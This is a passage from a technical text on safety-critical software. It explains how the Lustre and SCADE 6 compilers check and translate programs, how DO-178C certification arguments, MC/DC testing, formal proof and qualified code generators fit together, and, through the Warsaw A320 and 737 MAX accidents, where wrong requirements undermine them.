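| `count` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| `on` | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | T | F |

The faults at steps 1 and 2 do not trigger the alarm, because the good reading at step 3 resets the count to 0.

Some calculations need to run less often than others. The expression `x when c` has the value of `x` at the steps where `c` is true and no value at the others. The boolean stream `c` is the expression's *clock*. A node whose inputs are on a slow clock runs only when that clock is true, so sampling a node's inputs usually gives a different result from sampling its outputs. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) shows this with a node that counts up from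 0 and a clock that is true at every other step. Sampling the node's inputs gives 0, 1, 2, while sampling its output gives 0, 2, 4 because the node still runs at every step.

Lustre's fourth operator, `current`, brings a slow stream back to a faster clock by holding each value until the next one arrives.

### What the compiler rejects

The compiler for SCADE 6, the current industrial version of the language, applies four checks in turn and stops if one fails. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet describe all four as type systems in *Scade 6*. Each one labels every expression and has rules about which labels may go together. All four checks are decidable, so engineers never have to investigate an inconclusive result, but the compiler rejects some programs that would have worked.

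The compiler checks types, so it rejects `total = count + fault` when `count` is an integer and `fault` is a boolean. An array's size is part of its type, so the compiler also rejects a read of position 5 in a five-element array, whose positions run from 0 to 4.

**Clocks.** The following program tries to add a stream to a slower version of itself:

```
half  = true -> not pre half;
total = x + (x when half);
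```

`half` alternates between true and false, so `x when half` consists of x₀, x₂, x₄ and so on. To add `x` and `x when half` value by value, a program would have to add x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₄ and, eventually, x₅₀₀ to x₁₀₀₀. By step 1,000 it would be storing 500 old values, and the number would keep growing. Bourke and Pouzet use this example to explain why both sides of an addition must be on the same clock. A program that passes the clock check needs no such queue.

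**Causality.** The equation `x = x + 1` has no solution, and `x = x` has infinitely many. To exclude such equations, the compiler works out which variables each equation uses from the same step, and rejects the program if any variable depends on itself within that step. `pre` avoids this circularity because it reads a value from the previous step, which is already in memory. In the alarm, `count` depends on `last`, which depends only on the previous `count`. If the programmer forgets the `pre` and writes `last = 0 -> count`, the two variables depend on each other within the same step, and the compiler rejects the node.

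This check can reject a harmless program. Pagano's *Le Langage Scade 6 pour les systèmes embarqués* gives the example of a node with two inputs, `a` and `b`, that returns `a + 1` and the previous value of `b`. Connecting the first output to the second input creates no circular dependency, because `a + 1` does not depend on `b`. But the compiler normally turns a node into a single function, which cannot start until it has all its inputs. The engineer can avoid the rejection by telling the compiler to copy the node's equations into the program that uses the node.

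**Initialisation.** Suppose the programmer writes `last = pre count` and leaves out the `0 ->`. If the memory contains 7 when the controller starts and the first reading is faulty, the count becomes 8 and the alarm comes on at once. Whether an output can ever depend on nil is undecidable in general, so SCADE 6 uses a stricter rule. The compiler separates streams that always have a proper value from those that may be nil at the first step only, and allows `pre` only on the first kind. It rejects `pre (pre x)`, which would be nil for two steps, because `->` can replace only the first. To look two steps back, the programmer writes `0 -> pre (0 -> pre x)`.

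The old operator `current` does not fit this rule. If its clock is false for the first hundred steps, its result is nil for all of them. SCADE 6 replaced it with `merge(c; a; b)`, which takes its value from `a` when `c` is true and from `b` when `c` is false, so the programmer has to provide for both cases.

A program that passes the initialisation check is deterministic, meaning the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs. *Scade 6*, a survey of the language (Colaço, Pagano and colleagues, 2018), notes that certification standards generally require evidence of determinism.

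### From equations to a step function

After the checks, the compiler sorts the equations so that it computes every value before using it. In the alarm, `on` needs `count` and `count` needs `last`, so it has to reverse the order in which the programmer wrote them. A simplified version of the resulting C code looks like this:

```c
typedef struct { bool first; int32_t count; } State;

void alarm_step(bool fault, bool *on, State *s)
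{
    int32_t last, count;

    if (s->first) { last = 0; } else { last = s->count; }
    if (fault) { count = last + 1; } else { count = 0; }
    *on = (count >= 3);

    s->first = false;
    s->count = count;
}
```

A separate reset function sets `first` to true when the controller starts. The controller then calls `alarm_step` once per step. `alarm_step` is the function f from the general form above, with `fault` as its input, `on` as its output and `State` as its memory.

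The node needs one boolean and one integer of lasting memory, however long it runs. More generally, each `pre` adds one stored value and each `->` adds a flag for the first step, though the compiler can often share them. A node that uses other nodes also contains their memory. Lustre forbids recursion, so the total is finite and the compiler can calculate it before the program runs.

The compiler can usually choose among several valid orders, and some use less memory. Pagano gives the example of `y = 1 + pre x` and `z = x + 1`. If the program computes `y` first, it no longer needs the old `x` and can overwrite it with the new one. If it computes `x` first, it has to keep both values.

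The step function also has no loop, so every path through it has a fixed number of operations. `alarm_step` has two `if` statements and therefore at most four paths, and the time taken by the slowest is the worst-case execution time. Calculating this time for a real processor requires a specialised tool, because an operation's time depends on factors such as whether its data is already in the processor's fast cache memory. These tools overestimate rather than underestimate the time. Halbwachs and colleagues explain that code without loops allows a fairly accurate estimate.

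The language guarantees that each step's running time has a limit, but not that the limit is short enough. If the slowest step takes 12 milliseconds and the sensors must be read every 10, the compiler will accept the program but the timing check will fail. The engineers then have to simplify the program, move some calculations to a slower clock or choose a faster processor.

### From Grenoble to Airbus

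Control engineers were drawing precise block diagrams long before computers ran their controllers, and in the 1980s Airbus specified its control software in its own diagram notation. Engineers needed a way to turn such diagrams into programs. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs designed Lustre in Grenoble, starting in 1984 according to Bourke and Pouzet. The first widely cited paper on the language, *LUSTRE* by Caspi, Pilaud and colleagues, appeared in 1987. It already listed bounded memory and predictable execution time as requirements, and it ruled out unbounded loops and recursive functions to make execution time predictable.

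Lustre moved into industry in 1993, according to *The Synchronous Language Lustre*, a page by Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory where the work continued. Airbus and Merlin Gerin, an electrical equipment maker (now part of Schneider Electric) that built protection systems for nuclear power stations, supported the development of SCADE. SCADE gave Lustre a graphical editor and, from 1999, a qualified code generator called KCG. According to Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, around a hundred avionics systems at DAL A, the most demanding level, had used SCADE and KCG by 2017.

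Esterel Technologies took over SCADE's development in 2000 and later became part of Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software. Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design software, completed its purchase of Ansys on 17 July 2025. Regulators required the sale of two businesses, an optics group and a tool called PowerArtist, but not SCADE (Synopsys, 2025). Synopsys still offered SCADE in its March 2026 product announcement (Synopsys, 2026).

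SCADE is still under active development. Carter (2026), in *Advancing Embedded Software With 2026 R1 SCADE and Scade One Solutions*, reports that the latest release has better support for contracts, with automatic checks of preconditions and postconditions. The vendor also sells a newer product, Scade One, which uses a language called Swan and can import models from Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems. Carter, who works for the vendor, credits SCADE with "a proven 50% reduction in time and cost" but cites no study.

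The academic language is also still in use. *The Lustre V6 Reference Manual* (Jahier, Raymond and Halbwachs, 2025) documents its current version, and universities maintain several free languages related to it.

### State machines and arrays in SCADE 6

Until version 5, SCADE was essentially Lustre with a graphical editor. It was good at continuous control, such as keeping an aircraft level, but awkward for systems that switch between modes of operation. An engineer had to put each mode on its own clock and then combine the results by hand. SCADE 6, released in 2008, lets engineers write modes as a *state machine*:

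```
node heater(temp : int32) returns (on : bool)
automaton
  initial state Off
    on = false;
    until if temp < 18 resume Heating;
  state Heating
    on = true;
    until if temp > 21 resume Off;
returns on;
```

Exactly one state is active in each step. The program uses that state's equations and then checks its `until` condition to choose the state for the next step. If the temperature falls to 17 at step 40, the heater comes on at step 41. If the engineer writes `unless` instead of `until`, the program checks the condition before choosing the active state, so the change takes effect in the same step. The causality check would reject a program whose `unless` condition used `on`, because `on` depends on which state is active.

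State machines preserve the guarantees because the compiler translates them into ordinary equations. For the heater, the result is equivalent to this:

```
state = Off -> pre next;
next  = if state = Off
        then (if temp < 18 then Heating else Off)
        else (if temp > 21 then Off else Heating);
on    = (state = Heating);
```

A state machine adds one stored value, the current state. A program can take at most one transition per step, so it cannot cycle through states endlessly within a step. States can contain other state machines, which the compiler translates in the same way.

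The evidence for the guarantees is stronger for some parts of the language than for others. In their 2018 survey, Colaço and colleagues report formally defining the four checks for all of SCADE 6 but proving them correct only for the small core of equations. For state machines, users therefore also have to trust the translation and the testing of the compiler.

The other main addition was iteration over arrays. In SCADE 5, adding up five readings meant writing out all five terms, so a program for 500 readings was a hundred times longer. SCADE 6 has operators that apply a function along an array. For example, this equation determines whether any of 32 sensors is faulty:

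```
any = (fold $or$ <<32>>)(false, faulty);
```

The compiler turns it into a loop:

```c
any = false;
for (i = 0; i < 32; i++) {
    any = any || faulty[i];
}
```

The array's size is fixed at compile time, so the number of repetitions is fixed too and the worst-case time still has a limit. Another operator, `map`, applies a function to each element separately. It also works on nodes with memory, so `(map alarm <<32>>)(faulty)` creates 32 alarms, each with its own count. An array of booleans like `faulty` could also replace the bits in the first section's controller, which then wouldn't need the shift that went wrong with 32 sensors.

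If the program computes an array position while running, the compiler cannot check it in advance. SCADE 6 therefore requires the engineer to give a default, as in `(readings.[i] default 0)`, which the program uses when the position is out of range. This prevents the crash or more serious failure that an out-of-range access can cause in C, but the program continues with the default in place of a real reading. If 0 is a plausible temperature, the fault may be hard to notice.

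### Proving a property with an observer

A SPARK contract describes a single call, but engineers often want to prove something about a whole run, such as that train doors never open while the train is moving. In Lustre they can write the requirement as another node, an *observer*, whose output should be true at every step. Because an observer can have memory, it can refer to the past. This one checks that the alarm is on only if the last three readings were all faulty:

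```
node check(fault : bool) returns (ok : bool);
var on, f1, f2 : bool;
let
  on = alarm(fault);
  f1 = false -> pre fault;
  f2 = false -> pre f1;
  ok = not on or (fault and f1 and f2);
tel
```

`f1` and `f2` record whether the readings one and two steps ago were faulty. During testing, the team can run the observer alongside the program. A *model checker*, a tool that examines all possible runs, can prove that `ok` never becomes false.

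Ordinary induction, which GNATprove uses for loops, fails here because the proof must show that `ok` stays true after a step from any state in which it is true, including states the program can never reach. In one such unreachable state, the stored count is 1 although the previous reading was good. Two faults would then bring the count to 3 and turn on the alarm after only two faults in a row.

A method called *k-induction* solves this by using k consecutive steps instead of one. With k = 2, the proof has these parts:

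1. `ok` is true at steps 0 and 1. The count cannot be above 2 by then, so the alarm is off.
2. If `ok` is true at two consecutive steps, it is true at the step after them. Suppose the alarm is on at this third step. The count is then at least 3, so this reading was faulty and the count one step earlier was at least 2. That reading must have been faulty too, with a count of at least 1 before it. A good reading would have set that count to 0, so the first of the three readings was also faulty.

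Kind 2, a free model checker for Lustre, automates such proofs. It turns the program into formulas and passes them to SMT solvers (Garoche and Pesin, 2026), as GNATprove does. When k-induction is not enough, it can look for more facts that exclude unreachable states, such as a count of 1 after a good reading. If a property is false, Kind 2 produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. Garoche and Pesin use Kind 2 in a programming course for engineering students to check whether a student's node gives the same outputs as the teacher's for every possible input.

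SCADE has its own model checker, Design Verifier. Pouzet (2019), in *Scade 6, a Formal Language for Embedded Software Development*, reports that it has been most successful in rail, where the Paris transport operator RATP recommends formal verification to its suppliers. Some of these proofs involve formulas with about a million variables. Pouzet, who helped design SCADE 6, also describes obstacles to its use outside rail. Users need skill and patience, and it is often unclear where such proofs fit into existing development processes. The tool also treats floating-point numbers as exact fractions, so its proofs can miss rounding errors. This is a serious limitation for flight control, which uses floating-point numbers throughout.

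### Overflow, open-ended searches and imported C

None of the compiler's four checks prevents integer overflow. The alarm's count goes up by 1 at every faulty reading. If a sensor fails for good and the controller runs 100 steps a second, the count reaches the largest 32-bit integer after about 248 days. The next addition overflows, often to a large negative number, which would turn off the alarm while the sensor is still faulty. The programmer can avoid this by letting the count stop at 3:

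```
count = if not fault then 0
        else if last < 3 then last + 1
        else 3;
```

A proof about the original alarm might not reveal the problem. Suppose an observer checks that the alarm is always on after three faults in a row. This property holds for mathematical integers, which never overflow, and Garoche and Pesin warn that model checkers often assume such integers. A model checker that does would prove the property, although the real controller can violate it.

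Similarly, none of the four checks requires the engineer to rule out division by zero. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet illustrate SCADE 6 with a function that solves the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0. It divides by 2a, but the checks don't require the engineer to exclude a = 0. A team can look for such errors by running a sound analyser such as Astrée on the generated C, which has few of the features that make C hard to analyse.

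Lustre cannot express a list that grows as messages arrive, or a search that continues until it finds an answer. An engineer can instead give the search a fixed number of attempts per step and store its progress for the next one. A route planner, for example, might examine 50 junctions per step. This limits the step time, but the engineer has to decide what the controller should do while it waits for the route. That is a reasonable demand for a controller that has to respond within milliseconds anyway, but it would be a constant burden for software that works mostly on lists, text or files.

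Caspi and colleagues acknowledged in 1987 that many programs are easier to write in an ordinary language, so they let Lustre programs call functions written in C. SCADE allows this too, and even the quadratic solver has to import its square root function. The compiler checks the types of an imported function's inputs and outputs, but not the C code itself. If an imported function repeats a calculation until the error is small enough, and for some input the error never gets that small, the step will never finish.

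## How a certification argument is built from requirements to machine code

A certifier approves the machine code that runs in the vehicle. A MISRA C check, a SPARK proof or a SCADE model covers only some of the steps from the vehicle's requirements to that code, so developers must make it part of a longer argument. The avionics standard, DO-178C, sets out such an argument in stages. Engineers write requirements at several levels of detail, then write the code, and check each stage against the one before.

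### One requirement from the aircraft to the processor

Ground spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wings that rise after landing. They destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can grip. If the spoilers rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so suppose that their software is at level A. A simplified requirement for them takes five forms:

1. *System requirement*: the spoilers extend when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground, and at no other time.
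2. *High-level requirement*: the software commands extension when the spoilers are armed and either both main landing-gear legs are compressed or the main wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.
3. *Low-level requirement*: every 10 milliseconds, the software sets `extend` to true if `armed` is true and at least one of `compressed` and `spinning` is true. Otherwise it sets `extend` to false.
4. *Source code*: `extend = armed && (compressed || spinning);`
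5. *Object code*: the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code.

The aircraft's designers write the system requirement outside DO-178C, alongside a separate safety assessment that also sets the software's level. The software team must then show that each form complies with the previous one and that engineers can trace every item in both directions. Engineers can then find requirements that the program doesn't implement, as well as code that traces to no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

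Design work also produces *derived requirements*, which don't trace directly to any higher-level requirement. For instance, a programmer might decide to ignore any change in wheel speed that lasts less than 50 milliseconds, because the sensor is noisy. That could delay the spoilers, so the team has to send the new requirement to the engineers who do the safety assessment.

For the most important checks, DO-178C requires *independence*, meaning that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists ten such checks at level B, not counting those on test coverage. For example, independent reviewers must confirm that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Level A requires independence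 for more checks, but not all.

Engineers write tests from the requirements and run them on the object code. If they wrote the tests from the code, they would tend to accept whatever the code does as correct. Some tests use abnormal inputs, such as an impossible wheel speed. At least some tests have to run on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a program may behave differently on another processor. At level A, the team also has to verify any instructions the compiler added that have no counterpart in the source code, such as the array checks that Ada compilers insert.

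### Where a restricted language earns credit

A method earns *certification credit* if the certifier accepts it in place of the usual way of meeting an objective. Restricted languages earn most of their credit in the middle of the chain:

| What the team must show | Usual evidence | What a restricted language can replace |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | Independent review | Nothing |
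| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | Independent review | Part of the review, if both are in a mathematical notation |
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | Independent review | The review, if a qualified generator such as SCADE's writes the code or SPARK contracts state the requirements and a tool proves them |
| Source code follows the coding standard | Review | The review, if a qualified tool can check the rules |
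| Source code is accurate and consistent | Review and analysis | Much of the work on run-time errors, stack use and timing |
| Object code complies with low-level requirements | Tests | Many of the tests, if a proof covers the source code and the team can justify trusting the compiler |

MISRA C directly earns the least certification credit, because a MISRA check shows only that the code follows the project's chosen coding standard. It helps more with the accuracy and consistency objective. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* states that this objective explicitly includes stack use, worst-case execution time and the absence of run-time errors, all of which are easier to analyse when recursion, loops and pointers are restricted. AbsInt has an interest in this reading because it sells Astrée.

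### Modified condition/decision coverage

Tests based on requirements can fail to exercise all of the code, so the team also measures how much of the code's structure they cover. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds *decision coverage*, which requires every yes-or-no decision to come out both true and false during testing. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

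The spoiler code has one decision with three conditions. Four tests are enough:

| Test | `armed` | `compressed` | `spinning` | `extend` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `armed`, and the outcome changes, so `armed` independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for `compressed`, and tests 3 and 4 for `spinning`. Three tests would be too few, because each condition needs a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone, and three tests can contain at most two such pairs.

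Decision coverage requires only tests 1 and 2, but those would not reveal that a programmer had left out `|| spinning`. Testing every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition. Some avionics code has decisions with 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC normally requires about 37 tests.

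Full MC/DC does not guarantee that the tests find a mistake in the decision. Suppose the programmer forgets the parentheses:

```c
extend = armed && compressed || spinning;
```

C groups `&&` before `||`, so this code extends the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot has not armed them. The spoilers would therefore extend on every take-off run. All four tests in the table still pass and give full MC/DC of the faulty code. If the team replaces test 2 with one in which only `spinning` is true, the new set also satisfies MC/DC, and it exposes the fault. A good requirements-based test set would include a take-off anyway. The language can also help, since Ada rejects an expression that mixes `and` and `or` without parentheses, and MISRA C advises programmers to add them.

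Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, argues that MC/DC serves two purposes besides thorough testing. Because the tests must come from the requirements, a team can reach full coverage only if its requirements are about as detailed as the code. Coverage also exposes code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had left in a line that extends the spoilers in a maintenance mode, no requirements-based test would run it, and the coverage report would show that it had not run. A team that wants to replace MC/DC therefore needs another way to get all three benefits, but DO-178B, the edition then in use, did not explain the purpose of most of its objectives.

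### Replacing tests with proof

DO-178B let a team propose proof as an alternative to testing. This was difficult in practice because, as Rushby notes, much of the standard's language on verification used the word "test". DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, made proof a regular option.

The supplement requires a formal model to have an "unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and semantics" (quoted in Colaço's 2017 slides on SCADE 6). According to Rushby, the model must also cover everything the software can do, and the analysis must be sound. SPARK and SCADE meet the first condition, but full C doesn't because it has undefined behaviour.

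Under these conditions, proof can replace many reviews and the tests against low-level requirements, which engineers call unit tests. A SPARK team could write the low-level spoiler requirement as a postcondition:

```ada
Post => Extend = (Armed and (Compressed or Spinning))
```

A proof covers all eight combinations, including the take-off case that the first four tests missed. But a team without unit tests cannot measure their coverage, which also served the two other purposes that Rushby describes. Military Embedded Systems explains that DO-333 therefore adds four objectives for teams that replace unit tests with SPARK analysis. These teams must show that the proof covers every requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that the program has no unintended data flow, and that it contains no extraneous code. Proof and reviews together can meet these objectives.

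Proof about source code also leaves the compiler unchecked, and DO-178C applies to the executable program. Military Embedded Systems describes one way to check the compiler's output. The team compiles the contracts into the program as run-time checks and runs the integration tests, which test the parts of the program together. If the compiler had mistranslated a procedure, one of its contracts would very probably fail. The team then runs the same tests without the contracts and confirms that the outputs are identical. This argument is reasonable, but the case for the object code is weaker than the proof about the source because it relies on testing.

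DO-333 still calls for tests of the finished program on its real hardware. A proof about `spinning` cannot detect a wheel sensor connected to the wrong pin.

Airbus has used such methods since before the supplement existed. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues write in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the company began building formal tools into its verification work in 2001. Moy and Ledinot report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation both found it cost-effective to replace some tests with formal verification, mainly because it saved time when engineers had to repeat verification after a change. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and Ledinot for Dassault. The slides *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020) describe an avionics process in which proof is the normal way to verify units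 of C code and unit tests are the back-up.

Acceptance elsewhere has been slower. According to NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies*, NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 because it expected applicants and certifiers to need more guidance. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier surveys found apparent scepticism among regulators about theorem proving in critical software.

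### Tables of techniques in the rail and car standards

DO-178C states what a team has to show and largely leaves the method open. Holloway and Graydon found that the activities it describes are only suggestions, since an applicant may propose others. The railway standard EN 50716, the car standard ISO 26262 and the general standard IEC 61508 instead list techniques in tables, with a recommendation for each integrity level. ISO 26262 includes these entries for testing and verifying a software unit:

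| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage (every branch taken) | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

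Under standards that list recommended techniques in tables, a project gets some recognition simply for using a language subset. Under DO-178C, the subset matters mainly because it helps meet objectives. Tables make a project easier to plan and check, but a team can tick every recommended row without asking whether the techniques together cover the project's particular risks. The difference is smaller in practice because the table standards also let a team justify other choices.

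### Qualified tools and SCADE's code generator

Once a team relies on a tool instead of checking something itself, a fault in the tool can pass into the aircraft. A *qualified tool* comes with enough evidence that a certifier will accept its output without the checks it replaces. The companion document DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For level A software, the tool's role determines which one applies:

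| Role of the tool | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | A code generator | TQL-1 |
| It checks the software, and the team uses the result to omit other work as well | An analyser that proves there is no overflow, so that the team leaves out code to handle one | TQL-4 |
| It automates one check and could miss an error | A MISRA checker that replaces a manual review | TQL-5 |

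Most compilers are not qualified. Rushby gives this as one reason DO-178B required so much testing of the object code, since the tests would also reveal many compiler errors.

SCADE's code generator, KCG, is qualified at TQL-1. If engineers write the spoiler equation in SCADE as their low-level requirement, KCG turns it into C, and nobody has to review the C against the equation. Engineers still have to check the equation against the high-level requirement. They also have to test the object code, because an ordinary compiler translates the C.

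The case for trusting KCG resembles the case for level A software. Colaço and colleagues describe a specification whose formal rules define which programs KCG accepts and how it transforms them. One team wrote the generator from this specification, and an independent team tested it against the specification. KCG has about 50,000 lines of OCaml, an unusual choice for a qualified tool in 2005. The developers had to persuade certifiers that the code stayed close to the formal rules. According to Colaço's slides, they also wrote about 1,000 pages of design documents, about 500,000 lines of unit tests and their own tool for measuring OCaml code coverage.

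Other industries have accepted similar evidence. TÜV SÜD (2016), a German testing and certification company, certified KCG 6.6 for software up to SIL 3 under IEC 61508, SIL 4 under the railway standard and ASIL D in cars. The certificate applied only to that version and expired in November 2021. A new version of a code generator needs new evidence, because any change could introduce a fault.

None of this proves that KCG always produces correct code. Engineers can write infinitely many SCADE programs, and even 500,000 lines of tests cover only some of them. An unusual combination of features could still trigger a fault. Colaço and colleagues had a first handwritten proof for the core language, but thought that extending it to the full language with high confidence was infeasible unless a computer checked the proof.

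### Compilers with machine-checked proofs

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof of this kind. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program for writing software and mathematical proofs that checks every step of the proofs. They proved that if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, the assembly code behaves as the C source prescribes. The proof covers every source program whose behaviour is defined, but it excludes programs with an oversized shift, for example, so the language restrictions still matter.

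Huang and colleagues put CompCert at 135,000 lines and six person-years of work. Testing supports the proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah gave randomly generated programs to 11 C compilers and found that all of them sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover, and after its developers fixed them, tests that used about six years of processor time found no more.

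Vélus does the same for Lustre. According to Colaço and colleagues, it translates the core of the language and connects to CompCert, so linked proofs cover each step from the equations to the assembly code. The 2017 version did not cover resets, and state machines came later. With a complete tool of this kind, the spoiler equation would need neither a review of the generated C nor tests to catch compiler errors.

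CompCert has earned some certification credit. The German engine maker MTU qualified it for the controllers of emergency diesel generators under IEC 60880, the standard for the most critical software in nuclear power stations. In 2017, Colaço and colleagues wrote that industry was seriously considering CompCert, but that fitting a formal process to certification standards was not only a scientific problem. A certifier applying DO-330 expects requirements, plans, reviews and tests for a tool, and a theorem alone does not supply them. Vélus remains a research project with no known certification credit.

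The standards therefore give more credit to KCG, which has full process evidence but no complete proof, than to Vélus, which has a proof but little process evidence. This is partly reasonable, because Vélus's proof doesn't show whether the developers control its versions, document its limits or fix reported problems, and it relies on a formal description of the processor that somebody has to check. But a theorem about all programs is much stronger evidence of correct translation than any number of tests, and the qualification levels don't adequately reflect this.

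### When the requirement is wrong

Every check in the chain compares one description of the software with another, so the argument depends on the first description being correct. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C can treat correct software as safe only because it assumes the system requirements already include everything needed for safety. If they don't, a team that follows the standard may implement bad requirements correctly.

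The spoiler example is a simplified version of the logic on the Airbus A320, which contributed to an accident at Warsaw in September 1993. A Lufthansa A320 landed fast on a wet runway with a tailwind. The crew expected a crosswind and had lowered one wing, so the right landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the left. During those seconds the left leg was not compressed and the wheels, sliding on water, were not turning fast enough, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, but they also found that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its braking systems.

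In terms of the five forms, "on the ground" had become "both legs compressed or wheels spinning", and at Warsaw the two were not the same. The code did what its requirement specified. Its tests would have satisfied MC/DC, a SPARK proof would have succeeded, and KCG would have translated the equation faithfully. The strict conditions were there to keep the spoilers from extending in the air, and restricting the language doesn't determine how to balance that danger against the danger of the spoilers extending too late after landing.

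The Boeing 737 MAX had a more serious failure of the same kind. A function called MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed another 157.

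The 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators lists MCAS's dependence on a single sensor and Boeing's incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond as contributing factors. Under those assumptions, the design had met the certification requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported the same year that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator but had not simulated a faulty sensor together with the alarms it would set off. These mistakes occurred in the safety assessment, before the software team's part of the argument began.

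Formal methods can find some mistakes at this level. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes two projects at Rockwell Collins in which engineers translated early design models into a model checker's language. In the logic that selects an aircraft's flight modes, they found 26 errors through formal verification, 17 of them with the model checker. The engineers thought testing and inspection might have missed 13 of those 17. On a system that controls which information appears on the cockpit displays, they checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors.

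These results are useful, but they come from early versions, and later tests would have found some of the errors. The method also depends on someone stating the right property. A model checker could easily have shown that one faulty sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but an engineer who believed pilots would cope had no reason to write a property forbidding it.

Rushby suggests an additional defence, a small monitor that checks the system-level safety requirements during flight. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the monitored software's outputs. This turns a dangerous action into a loss of function, which is often less serious. The monitor is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, but they also have to get its requirements right.

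### How much evidence supports the standards

DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives makes software safe enough. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument, they found that for many groups of objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why the group is sufficient. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives belong at which level. Rushby had made the criticism more bluntly in the slides *Scientific Certification*, writing that standards of this type have "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals".

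The difficulty is greatest for failure rates. Regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. In one derivation of this figure, Rushby considers a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions (10 in each of 10 systems), each condition must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected in the life of the fleet.

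Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing. Being 95% confident of it would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or 1,000 years of flying by a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. DO-178C instead requires more evidence of correctness at higher levels. By Rushby's count, DO-178B had 28 objectives at level D and 66 at level A. It is not obvious how meeting 38 more objectives lowers a tolerable failure rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

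Rushby offers a way to connect the two. Call software *perfect* if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but one can estimate the probability. Then, roughly,

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

More evidence of correctness lowers the first factor, the probability of imperfection, and testing lowers the second. Rushby judged from the known incidents that recent aircraft software might fail about once in 10⁷ hours or more often. If extensive testing makes the second factor about 10⁻³, the standard would be achieving a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴. These are rough guesses, and Rushby admits taking shortcuts in the mathematics, such as mixing failures per hour with failures per use. Still, they support the critics' point that the standard may contribute much less to safety than a figure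 of 10⁻⁹ suggests.

The main reply to the critics is the service record. Rushby, himself one of the critics, wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also nearly eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground, a type that had previously caused half of all deaths in aviation.

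The record is good but includes some narrow escapes. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up and climbed after leaving Perth. Its software had used data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. Australian investigators found that engineers had tested the software against its original requirements, which did not cover this combination of failures. The pilots regained control, and the FAA later issued an emergency directive requiring all 777 operators to install new software, according to Aviation Today (2010).

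Whether the record still holds after the 737 MAX crashes depends on how a software error is defined. MCAS met its requirements, so it was correct in the sense of DO-178C. Rushby's definition of perfect software uses the requirements the software should have had, and MCAS did not meet those. By that definition, software has contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

It is also unclear how much of the record is due to the standard. Rushby lists other possible causes: investigators study every accident and publish what they learn, aircraft designs change slowly, a few experienced companies do most of the work, and Boeing and Airbus supervise their suppliers closely. Every modern airliner has followed some version of the same standard, so there is no comparison group. Rushby worried that outsourcing to less experienced companies would remove some of these protections and show how much the standard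 achieves without them.

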